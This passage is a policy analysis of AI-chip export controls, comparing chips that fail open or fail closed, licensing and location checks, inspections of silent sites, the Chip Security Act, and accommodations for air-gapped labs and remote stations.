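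The defense of chips that stop working comes from supporters of licensing. CNAS argues that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. The operating licenses it proposes would resemble product keys for commercial software, and customers would know about them when they bought the chips. It notes that companies already use similar security features to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones and to check chips in Google's data centers. CNAS would apply the controls mainly to data-center AI chips. That partly answers Nvidia, which lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of its processors.

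Being open about the license terms answers the complaint about secrecy, but customers still depend on someone else's decision to renew their licenses. Nvidia's security argument is weaker against a good licensing scheme than against a simple remote command, because designers can require several signatures and build several kinds of lock into one chip. These measures reduce the risk that someone will misuse or disable the system, but they don't eliminate it.

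The commercial argument is harder to settle. Nvidia fears that switches would drive customers away, and a government with a choice of suppliers would have good reason to avoid a chip that a foreign regulator can stop. China's complaint suggests that suspicion alone can cause trouble for a supplier. CNAS thinks the controls could help American sales overall. The United States now relies on broad export restrictions, which encourage foreign buyers to remove American products from their supply chains, but reliable on-chip controls might let it restrict only certain users and uses. CAIS Action Fund makes a similar argument for location checks.

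A buyer whom the United States would otherwise refuse is better off with a locked chip than with none, but an ally that can already buy unlocked chips would only lose by switching to locked ones. CNAS's argument therefore works best for exports to countries with a high risk of diversion, which is also where CNAS suggests starting. Extending the locks to close allies would add less security and give rival chipmakers an easy selling point.

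### Pressure on a host whose chips keep working

If the chips fail open, other governments and the supplier still have some influence, because the state will eventually want firmware, spare parts or new chips, which they can withhold.

Withholding firmware has the least effect. The installed version keeps working, and a cluster with no outside connections is less exposed to the security holes that updates fix. Over time, the state would miss performance improvements and support for new software, and it might have to do its own debugging. This is an inconvenience for a state with good engineers, and it wouldn't interrupt a training run that was already going well.

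Losing access to spare parts would matter more, but the effect would be gradual. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the state could replace none of them, it would have 9,500 of its 10,000 chips after one year and about 7,700 after five. The total computing done in the first year would fall by only 2% or 3%. Failures of power supplies, cooling equipment and network switches could cause more trouble, though the state could take parts from broken servers or buy many of them elsewhere. A state that planned the break would also have stockpiled parts beforehand.

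New shipments are the strongest source of pressure on a host state. Ten thousand H100s are a small cluster by current standards, and a state that wants to keep up with the leading developers needs newer chips in much larger numbers. Petrie suggested that owners who refused to install licensing firmware could lose their presumption of approval for later exports, and perhaps their warranty. The same incentive could keep a host connected. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes Nvidia's new rule for cloud companies outside the United States, which shows that a supplier can demand monitoring without building a lock into the chip.

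Smuggling weakens this pressure. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were taking computers containing the company's chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, fourteen times the number in this case's cluster. Replacing the 500 chips that fail in a year would take less than 0.4% of that number. The state could also try to rent computing abroad. IANS reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule in November 2026 against one form of this, the use of restricted technology through data centers in third countries.

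Supply pressure works best before the break, while the state still has deliveries to lose. Whether it can deter the break depends on what the state expects to gain. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to suggest when an agreement without automatic enforcement would be stable. Members would have to detect a violation early enough that the violator had at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed. They would also have to believe that an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation shows why these figures go together. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, then breaking the agreement is worth:

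0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

At these values, the state gains almost nothing by breaking the agreement. If early detection reduced its chance of winning to 50%, breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.68, and chips that failed open might be safe enough. If the state believed that a year of uninterrupted computing gave it a 90% chance, the value would rise to 1.2, and an alert would probably not deter it. A 90% chance seems unlikely with 10,000 chips, which are a small share of the world's supply, but it would be more plausible for a state that cut off a million.

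## Investigating chips that have stopped reporting

A chip that fails open keeps working after it misses a check, so any response has to come from people. The verifier knows only that an expected message didn't arrive. The missing message is a stronger reason to investigate if lawful sites rarely stop reporting.

### How much silence reveals

Suppose a regulator tracks 10,000 sites, and 1% of them hold diverted chips. Of those 100 sites, 90 stop reporting, and the other 10 find a way to keep up appearances. Among the 9,900 lawful sites, 5% also go silent because of broken cables, poor links or security policies. The chance that a silent site holds diverted chips is then:

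(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

A regulator that treated silence as proof of diversion would be wrong about more than five in six silent sites. If operators registered isolated sites before disconnecting them, so that only 0.5% of lawful sites were silent without an explanation, the unexplained silent sites would include the same number of diverters but far fewer lawful sites.

| | Without a register | With a register |
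|---|---|---|
| Silent sites with diverted chips | 90 | 90 |
| Lawful sites silent without explanation | 495 | About 50 |
| Chance that an unexplained silent site holds diverted chips | 15% | 65% |
| Diversions found by visiting 100 such sites | About 15 | About 65 |

Visits to 100 sites chosen at random from the full 10,000 would find about one diversion. These rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how common diversion is. If only 0.1% of sites held diverted chips, the chances in the table would fall to about 2% and 15%.

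A diverter can also register a false isolated site. If half of the 90 silent diverters did this, the chance that an unexplained silent site holds diverted chips would drop from 65% to 48%. The register would then contain about 445 honest sites and 45 false ones, so a registered site would be about nine times as likely as an average site to hold diverted chips. If all 90 registered, investigators who checked only unexplained silent sites would find none of them. The regulator therefore needs to confirm that a site is real before accepting its registration, and to visit some registered sites afterward.

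### Faults, explanations and paperwork

The easiest step is to rule out a fault. The verifier can repeat the challenge from a second landmark server, in case the first one has failed, and ask whether other customers of the same network have lost service. It can also check which chips have stopped responding, and how many. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips per year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so one silent chip is routine. If 400 chips stopped responding overnight while the rest kept responding, a network switch might have failed, or someone might have removed the chips.

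Next, the verifier asks the operator what happened and when contact will resume. The operator can lie, but the verifier can check a specific answer. For example, a network company can confirm a cable fault, and a repair firm can confirm that it received a batch of broken servers. If the operator can restore the connection, a timed location check may show where the chips are now, though not where they were while out of contact.

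The seller may be better placed than the government to ask a customer why its chips stopped reporting. Under BIS guidance, "red flags" in a transaction oblige an exporter to inquire, and exporters can't "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. A customer that orders more chips after its last shipment stopped reporting would arguably raise a red flag. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what later buyers do with resold chips unless they know that a reseller intends to divert them. A record of chips that stopped reporting without explanation would make it harder for these companies to claim they didn't know about a planned diversion.

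If the answers are unsatisfactory, the investigator checks the shipping records. The export license and customs filings give the declared quantity and destination, which the investigator compares with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the data center's receiving log. If the filings list 2,400 chips and the receiving log lists 1,800, the other 600 are unaccounted for.

Chips may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and then a reseller before they reach a data center. There are only a few large distributors but many small resellers, and a US investigator may have no right to see a foreign reseller's books. People can also forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low on effectiveness for these reasons, and think the checks would mainly show whether US companies are selling directly to prohibited customers.

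The records are still useful because an inspector needs to know what should be in the building. BIS's own records show how much companies have shipped over time, but not what each site holds today, and its general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs. Data Center Validated End Users, operators that BIS has approved in advance, already have to keep such logs and report twice a year. Extending that duty to other large buyers would give investigators a list to compare with the chips in the racks.

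### Inspection by video

A video inspection costs less than a visit and can happen sooner. The operator can install fixed cameras that the auditor can view at any time. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material similarly, using cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. A guided walkthrough suits a site whose chips have stopped reporting better because it needs no equipment in place beforehand.

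The auditor should have the video begin outside, so that the building is recognizable, and then choose which racks to see. The auditor might ask staff to open a particular server, read out its serial number, or hold up a code sent moments earlier. Such requests make it harder for a host to play an old recording or generate false video with AI, though Avellar and Grunewald still consider real-time deepfakes a significant threat. For fixed cameras, they suggest placing each one in view of another and adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment. A host would then have to defeat several systems at once.

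A live video inspection doesn't require connecting the cluster to an outside network, because the camera can use its own line. The operator of a secret site may refuse to allow any camera. Even if the video is genuine, inspectors can't tell a convincing dummy server from a working one on screen.

### Inspection on site and the Super Micro case

Dummy servers can also fool visitors. In the Super Micro case, replicas with serial-number stickers allegedly served this purpose. US prosecutors charged three men, including an executive and another senior employee. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

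An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers could have approved that site. The alleged methods suggest what a better visit would include:

- **People:** The operator names its representatives before the visit, and the inspector checks the credentials of everyone who turns up.
- **Labels:** The inspector examines the labels and stickers for signs that someone has removed or replaced them.
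- **Working chips:** The inspector picks servers at random and confirms that they run. The best proof is a signed reply to a fresh challenge.
- **The building:** The inspector checks whether the site has enough power and cooling. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need up to 700 kW before counting the rest of the equipment. A room full of replicas uses almost nothing.

The number of servers an inspector needs to test depends on what share the host has replaced with dummies. If half are dummies, ten random tests will find at least one 99.9% of the time. If only 5% are dummies, the inspector needs 59 tests for a 95% chance. The inspector has to choose the servers, because the host could pick only genuine ones.

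The footage, photographs and serial numbers should go into a record that later inspectors can consult. Inspectors might then catch an operator that shows the same 500 chips at two sites. BIS could also use the record to decide whether to renew an export license.

Even a thorough visit covers only the place the operator has declared. Avellar and Grunewald cite Iraq, where the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began to use a much broader range of information about each state. Similarly, an inspector who finds an empty rack in Malaysia can show that chips are missing, but needs shipping records, informants or intelligence to find out where they went.

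### Recalling a chip at random

Investigators can also ask an owner to send in a chip. Under the return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose, BIS would pick a serial number at random from a central registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would confirm its identity and return it. A late chip, a missing chip or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation or inspection.

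Sending a chip away for inspection requires no network connection, so it is technically suited to isolated clusters. Data centers already swap out broken chips, and BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock during the inspection. This would still be a problem for sites whose security rules forbid hardware from leaving.

The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. It gives only moderate protection, because a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours. A smuggler with good contacts could remove a chip from a server in Shenzhen and have it at the embassy in Kuala Lumpur the next day. Requiring an established shipping company, as the proposal suggests, would help because the company's records would show where it collected the package. Asking for 20 chips at once would also help, because the smuggler would have to get each one back from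 a customer who had paid for it and was probably using it.

Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognize a replica, or an ordinary chip carrying another chip's serial number. Testing the chip's signing key would be more reliable than reading its label, but the embassy would need a compatible server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

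### Penalties and the cost of delay

If the evidence shows a violation, BIS can impose civil penalties by itself. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which has to obtain an indictment and, if the suspect is abroad, extradition. US export law also applies to foreign companies that resell the chips, though it is hard to collect a fine from a shell company.

A chip's silence is a violation only if a rule or the terms of an export license require the chip to report. An exporter or regulator that wants to act on a missed check should write that requirement into the license terms before the sale. A host state that has barred inspectors can ignore the procedure, but a company that wants more chips has a reason to cooperate.

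The chips keep computing during the investigation. If repairs, questions, records checks and a site visit took 60 days in total, a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations before anyone opened a rack. The delay may be tolerable in smuggling cases, since the penalty can still deter the next smuggler, but under an agreement that limits training, the violation might already be complete.

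### Who has time to investigate

The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say that even this would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its duties. The money would also have to cover much more than AI chips.

A register would reduce the workload by less than readers might infer from the table above. If a visit occupies two inspectors for a week, including travel and paperwork, and an inspector works 46 weeks a year, visiting all 585 silent sites in the example once a year would take about 25 inspectors. With a register, visiting only the 140 or so unexplained sites would take six. Visiting all 445 registered sites every year as well would bring the total back to 25, while visiting a random fifth of them would bring it to ten.

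Private companies could do some of the investigating. Avellar and Grunewald favor letting exporters or accredited auditors carry out checks alongside BIS, but no system for accrediting auditors exists yet. Nvidia already checks customer sites after shipment, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* relays a report that the company also telephoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine.

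Nvidia knows its products and customers better than BIS does, but it profits from selling to those customers. An auditor paid by the operator has a similar conflict of interest. BIS could repeat a small random share of private inspections to keep the inspectors honest.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the main US proposal for a fail-open control. It would require exported AI chips to come with some means of detecting diversion, but the chips would keep working if a check failed. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House bill, which dates from May 2025. FDD Action lists Senator Tom Cotton as the lead sponsor of the Senate version.

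The chip bill's best chance of passing is now as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that Senate leaders' package of amendments would include the chip bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that his approval was the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the chip bill and two other export-control bills. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bill will probably become law. The final text was due within days, and its wording may differ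 from the amendment that Huizenga drafted for the House in June.

That amendment gives the Commerce Department 210 days after enactment to report on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the final rule would be due at the end of 2027. It would cover data-center AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, but not chips inside the United States. Chips bought there and smuggled abroad might therefore never have had to report, so no one would notice that their reports were missing.

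The requirement has become looser over time. An earlier wording, which Avellar and Grunewald quote, called for mechanisms that "implement location verification". The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 called for reliable verification of whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires this only as far as it fits the recommendations in Commerce's own report, so the department could limit the requirement by recommending little.

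The amendment lists three mechanisms and lets Commerce approve others that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip.

| Mechanism in the June amendment | Can an isolated site use it? | What a failed check might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | Yes, if it admits auditors | Missing chips, dummy servers or refusal of entry |
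| Periodic statements from a reliable company that it can account for every chip | Yes, if the company qualifies | A late statement or one that doesn't match other records |
| Timed replies to a trusted landmark server | No | No reply, or one too slow to rule out a forbidden place |

The company statements that the amendment calls "attestations" are promises by an organization, not reports signed by a chip. They can come from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. A US company must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Attestations would suit an American cloud provider with a data center in Europe. A foreign government laboratory would more likely need audits, unless Commerce accepted it or a trusted third party as reliable.

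Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and parties. For example, it might require timed replies from a Malaysian cloud company and audits at a declared isolated site in Japan. It could also require companies to report each chip's location and current user, and keep a record of this information. The record could serve as the register of isolated sites and as the list for choosing which chips to recall.

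### What the Act does when a check fails

Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. This is the text's most important gap, because Commerce could leave that duty out. A company might then see a thousand chips stop reporting and have no obligation under the new rule to tell anyone.

If Commerce includes the duty, it has to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before a report is due. The chip works normally during this grace period. The text doesn't specify how long the period should be. Seven days might be enough for a city data center with two network lines, while a remote site waiting for a spare satellite dish could need a month. Commerce should publish the periods in advance, because a vague standard would let a diverter delay reporting by claiming one false repair after another.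 The duty could also cover evidence of tampering, such as attempts to disable a check or falsify its result, but a long repair period makes less sense in those cases.

The amendment also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.) Nor does it direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Congress therefore isn't ordering a kill switch, but the clause doesn't expressly ban one. To require one, Commerce would have to find its authority elsewhere, and lawyers would probably dispute whether that authority exists.

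### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, objects that the bill's tracking requirements are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsors said from the start that the technology existed. In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

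Foster is a sponsor recalling a conversation, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. Less than three weeks after that interview, it announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud companies. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider compliance program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia can't easily argue that tracking connected chips is infeasible while requiring customers to do it. The objection is stronger for isolated sites, where timed checks can't work, but the June amendment allows audits there instead.

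Nvidia objects to backdoors on security grounds, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) also reports. The June text partly answers this objection by barring any reading of the Act that would direct Commerce to seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. Unlike an audit, however, a location check still adds software that answers messages from outside, and any such software can contain flaws.

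Commerce could waive the requirements if three conditions were met: they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, they were inconsistent with national security, and existing export powers couldn't address foreign rivals selling chips without such checks. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis. The department could also recommend letting companies sell to more countries if their chips carry approved mechanisms, which would give chipmakers something in return for adding them.

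Other critics think the Act requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that an operator with enough warning can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise and read the March version, but the June amendment uses the same word. Commerce could fix this in its rule by requiring some visits at short notice. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines, but these are upper limits, and Commerce could act sooner.

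Newsroom America reports that Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. If the chips enforced those licenses themselves, the United States would move from a control that fails open to one that fails closed. An isolated site that could satisfy the Chip Security Act with an occasional audit would then need a steady supply of licenses to keep its chips running.

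## Accommodating lawful sites that are isolated or poorly connected

Foster's planned license requirement would apply to honest operators as well as smugglers, and some honest operators have no steady outside connection. Operators of classified networks and laboratories guarding their models keep their systems offline on purpose, and would refuse a connection even if a regulator paid for it. Crews on ships and at remote stations would welcome a connection but can't count on having one. An accommodation that works for a ship may therefore be unacceptable to a laboratory.

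### Sites that refuse contact

Governments are the clearest case of lawful users with isolated sites. Google sells an edition of its cloud that runs on the customer's own site and, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, needs no connection to an external network. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, has given this edition a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to Secret. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the services covered as of April 2026. According to a Google Cloud announcement that month, air-gapped customers can also run Google's Gemini models.

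Private customers can buy much the same thing from Cirrascale, a cloud company that offers Gemini through Google's system in connected or fully air-gapped form. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* repeats the company's statement that the product is for regulated industries, including health care and financial services. A regulator can't infer from these target markets how many hospitals or banks run isolated clusters. A hospital has less reason than an army to refuse all contact, because its main worry is that patient data might leak, and a license request contains no patient data.

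AI developers isolate clusters to stop other states from stealing model weights. The usual reference for this kind of security is a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. According to SecurityWeek, RAND thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-facing model against the most capable attackers, and that some of the necessary defenses could take five years to deploy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

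RAND's top level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is for systems that could plausibly survive a top-priority operation by such an attacker. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements that would let leading labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research and could afford to go offline, because it would earn more by using its models internally than by selling access.

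The draft prohibits all connections between the lab's SL5 network and outside networks. Incoming data waits in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review anything suspicious. The systems that hold the weights sit in further enclosures, where hardware limits outgoing data to a rate so low that copying out a whole model would take impractically long.

A license file could pass through the staging area like any other small file. A request from the chip is harder to allow because it has to leave the site. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* needs about 10 kB of random numbers from each chip, or 100 MB for 10,000 chips. If a thief filled all 100 MB with stolen weights every month, leaking a 1 TB model would take more than 800 years. But the speed limit in the SL5 draft protects only secrets that are much larger than the permitted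 output, and an encryption key or the description of a new training method would easily fit into 100 MB. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting such methods from highly capable states could also require isolated facilities. A lab therefore has good reason to let licenses in but refuse to send requests out.

In other respects, the lab and the regulator want similar hardware. Thiergart and colleagues call for chips with a built-in identity, attestation and protection against tampering, all of which licensing also requires. But while the lab wants to keep intruders out of its chips, the regulator also has to keep the lab from changing them.

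### Sites that want contact

In July 2025, the US Air Force tested a portable, air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud during an exercise in Guam. In *Google Distributed Cloud at the edge powers U.S. Air Force Mobility Guardian*, Najmi and Kobuke (2025) report that airmen used it to transcribe and translate, to process air-defense data, and to find repair instructions in hundreds of pages of technical manuals. The appliance synchronized with the core network once the connection returned. Najmi and Kobuke work for Google, so this is a vendor's account. Still, the Air Force clearly expects to run AI in places with intermittent connections. Merchant ships, polar stations and mines would face the same connection problem, but without military secrecy.

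These sites will often fail a timed location check, but licensing can work over a much poorer connection. At 1 kB per license, a station with 100 chips needs 100 kB. A connection of 2,400 bits per second, about the speed of an early satellite phone, would deliver that in under six minutes. If the station first had to send out 10 kB per chip, that would take just under an hour. The station could therefore keep its chips licensed with one slow call a week.

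Unreliable power may cause more trouble than limited bandwidth. A station that runs on a generator can lose power often, and most of the off-switch designs require a new license after each restart. Frequent restarts can also weaken the off-switch itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* includes a backup security block that uses 10,000 secret bits shared with the regulator instead of cryptography. Each license reveals up to 50 of these bits. The paper allows for roughly 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most half of the bits. A station that restarted every week would use 200 licenses in less than four years, which could reveal all of them.

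### Costs of failing open and failing closed

If the chips are designed to keep working without network contact, an isolated site can continue computing, but its operator has to satisfy the regulator in some other way, usually through audits. These take up staff time and bring outsiders near sensitive equipment. The operator also has to disclose that the site exists. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* expects data centers to attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, and a stolen register of secret sites would make it much easier for them to find targets. Honest operators on the register would also face some suspicion, because people who divert chips have a reason to register too.

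The trade association TechNet, which opposes the Chip Security Act as drafted, objects that continuous location checks need a network connection that secure sites often lack. It also says foreign governments might see any remote check as giving the United States a view into systems on their soil, even if it reads no user data, and respond by requiring local alternatives to American hardware. TechNet would rather have technical experts develop standards before Congress writes mechanisms into law.

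The bill would allow audits, which answers the objection about connections. On sovereignty, Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* replies that companies, not the US government, would prove where the chips are. That may not reassure a ministry whose chips come from an American company. Huizenga's June amendment would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries with data-localization or privacy laws, and to be flexible where those laws make it necessary. CSET suggests a testing period in which each responsible company chooses its own form of location verification, before BIS decides whether to mandate one. It also wants a certified third party to run the servers. Both proposals would partly address TechNet's objections.

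Failing closed is harder on lawful sites. A late license stops the work, someone has to obtain and deliver each renewal, and the operator depends on a signer who may answer to a foreign government. The deliveries also give attackers a way in. With monthly licenses, an attacker would know that someone carries a file from a connected machine into the protected site twelve times a year. The Stuxnet worm probably reached Iran's isolated uranium-enrichment plant on removable drives. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the methods attackers might use.

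| Site | Main cost if chips fail open | Main cost if chips fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Classified government network | Disclosing the site and admitting auditors | A foreign signer could stop military work |
| Air-gapped commercial cloud | Audits on the premises of many customers | The vendor has to get renewals to every customer on time |
| Lab guarding model weights | Outsiders near the weights | Regular deliveries that an attacker could exploit |
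| Hospital or bank | Modest, since the building is already known | Loss of a service that patients or customers rely on |
| Ship or remote station | Suspicion whenever the link fails, and expensive visits | A shutdown far from anyone who can bring a license |

Classified networks and labs are badly affected whether their chips fail open (keep running without network contact) or fail closed (stop running). A ship is affected much less if its chips fail open, because its operator has nothing to hide and would answer checks whenever possible.

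### The argument over license files

Under one early proposal, large GPU installations would need periodic permission from an authority to keep running. When critics and supporters of licensing debated the proposal online, one critic objected that it would disable any large scientific computer or AI system that has to stay offline, for example because it handles personal data, trade secrets or classified material. The critic also objected that whoever granted permission would hold a kill switch over every large GPU application in critical infrastructure, and argued that both effects would seriously damage national security.

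The proposal's supporter replied that the chip's software only needs a small cryptographic token, which somebody can carry into an air-gapped system, and doesn't have to send any messages. The supporter suggested a separate regulatory path for systems where even this was impossible, and guessed that Nvidia would gladly make special versions at the right price. Another participant thought the air gap was no problem, since a license server inside the isolated network could check signed files that state how long each machine may run.

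Licensing doesn't have to disable offline systems, because the permission a chip needs can be delivered on a drive. This argument leaves out the harder engineering, such as building a clock that the host can't set back and a server that it can't copy.

The kill-switch objection still applies, because a license carried to the site gives its signer the same power as one issued over a live connection. The supporter answered that US regulators would sign for American buyers, other countries would set up their own agencies, and international agreements would keep unlocked hardware from becoming the norm. This would remove the dependence on a foreign signer, but each government could then license whatever it liked for itself. The arrangement suits a scheme meant to restrain companies, the supporter's main concern, but would do little under a treaty meant to restrain states.

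The critic also compared the plan to the Clipper chip and thought it assumed an almost all-powerful adversary. The supporter answered that ordinary consumers would never deal with the system, that it relied mostly on standard cryptography, and that it seemed unlikely to do worse than no regulation. For an honest isolated site, however, the plan can be worse than no regulation, because a courier's van breaking down could affect the cluster.

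### The price of a missed renewal

How much worse depends on how often renewals fail. Suppose that an hour on one chip is worth $3, which is an assumption and not a quoted price. Then 10,000 idle chips cost:

10,000 × 24 × $3 = $720,000 per day

Suppose also that each renewal has a 1% chance of arriving late, and a late one stops the cluster for two days. The expected loss per renewal is 0.01 × 2 × $720,000 = $14,400, or about $173,000 a year with monthly renewal and $58,000 with quarterly renewal. The table compares these losses with the operations a hostile host of the same size could perform if it cut the link just after a renewal.

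| Renewal | Expected loss to an honest site per year | Operations left to a hostile host |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | $749,000 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Monthly | $173,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Monthly, with a three-day reserve | None, if delays never exceed three days | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Quarterly | $58,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Yearly | $14,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Even the monthly figure is less than 0.1% of the $263 million that the cluster's time is worth in a year, so large, well-run sites can afford frequent renewal. But that figure is an average, and a single failure costs $1.44 million. The rental price is also a poor guide to what an outage would cost a hospital or an air-defense unit.

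Moving from monthly to quarterly licenses would save each compliant site about $115,000 a year, but it would give a host that stops complying another 60 days of computing, worth $43.2 million at the same rental price. On these figures, the savings exceed the expected loss only if fewer than about one site in 375 stops complying each year. The real threshold should be lower, since a forbidden training run could do far more harm than the chips' rental price suggests.

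Suppose a remote station has 100 chips and a 10% chance of missing each monthly renewal, and loses ten days of work each time it misses one. It would lose about $86,000 worth of computing a year, or 3.3% of its total, which is fifty times the share that the large cluster loses. Yet the station is much less dangerous, because its chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in a full year, roughly half of what the large cluster could do in a week. A regulator could therefore safely give such a station a license for a whole year.

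A diverter could abuse this leniency by registering 100 small stations and then moving their chips into one building. Tying each license to a chip wouldn't prevent this, because the license moves with the chip. A fixed cap on how many chips can link to each other would help, as would unannounced visits to a few of the supposed stations.

### Reserves and longer licenses

As the table shows, a small reserve can protect an honest site better than a longer license. If deliveries are rarely more than three days late, three spare days prevent the outages and give a hostile host only 10% more computing than a monthly license alone. Quarterly licenses give the host three times as much computing as monthly ones and still leave some outages. Monthly licenses require the operator to pay for eight more deliveries a year than quarterly ones, which a large site can easily afford. The reserve should consist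 of licenses that the chips haven't loaded yet, since a loaded allowance disappears in a power cut.

Where deliveries can be weeks late, a site needs a larger reserve of licenses, which a host could collect and then stop complying. The regulator could keep part of the reserve outside the site, perhaps with an embassy or an accredited company in the same country. An honest operator could then get an emergency license within hours, but a host that had expelled the inspectors would not get one.

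Regulators could offer longer licenses to sites that pass an audit. This is a sensible reward for operators that find license deliveries difficult, and it reduces the number of files entering a secure site. But a diverter could pass the audit with real chips, collect 90-day licenses and ship the chips abroad the next day. A sealed device that logs whether the chips are still in the building would make longer licenses safer, as long as the regulator reads the log before renewing them. A good audit record offers little protection against a state that plans to break an agreement openly, because the state can comply fully until it leaves the agreement.

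### Gateways and signers

A one-way gateway that only lets data in would save a secure site from delivering most files by hand. The gateway could accept only files of exactly the right length and format, check the signature on a separate machine, and discard everything else. This would limit what an attacker could send, though a flaw in the checking software could still let a malicious file through. A lab that followed the SL5 draft might have to carry files in through its staging area instead, because the draft forbids external network connections.

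An inward gateway gives a diverter no new way to move chips or obtain licenses, though it does nothing to prevent stockpiling.

Letting data out is riskier for the site than letting it in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway for monitored clusters that removes hidden channels, such as variations in timing or in the analog signal and information hidden in message headers, which later checks on the recorded data would miss. The design uses passive fiber splitters and needs no processor that both the host and the verifier trust. If it works, a hospital or a commercial cloud could send out license requests with little fear of leaking anything else, though an intelligence agency would probably still refuse to send them.

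Having several authorized signers protects an operator if one fails or turns hostile. But if any one signature is enough, a smuggler needs to bribe or deceive only the weakest signer. Requiring signatures from two of three signers would keep most of the reliability and make corruption harder.

For sites abroad, the host government could be the only signer for chips it has bought. The lock would then stop a thief or a disloyal reseller without giving the US government control over an ally's military computers. But a government that was helping the smugglers could sign whatever they needed. The arrangement is therefore reasonable for close allies worried about theft but unsuitable for countries where officials might be involved in diversion.

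### Cleared inspectors

Even very secret sites admit some outsiders. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest internal clearance can enter if a cleared employee escorts them continuously and logs what they do. An auditor can work under those conditions if the auditor, not the escort, chooses which servers to test.

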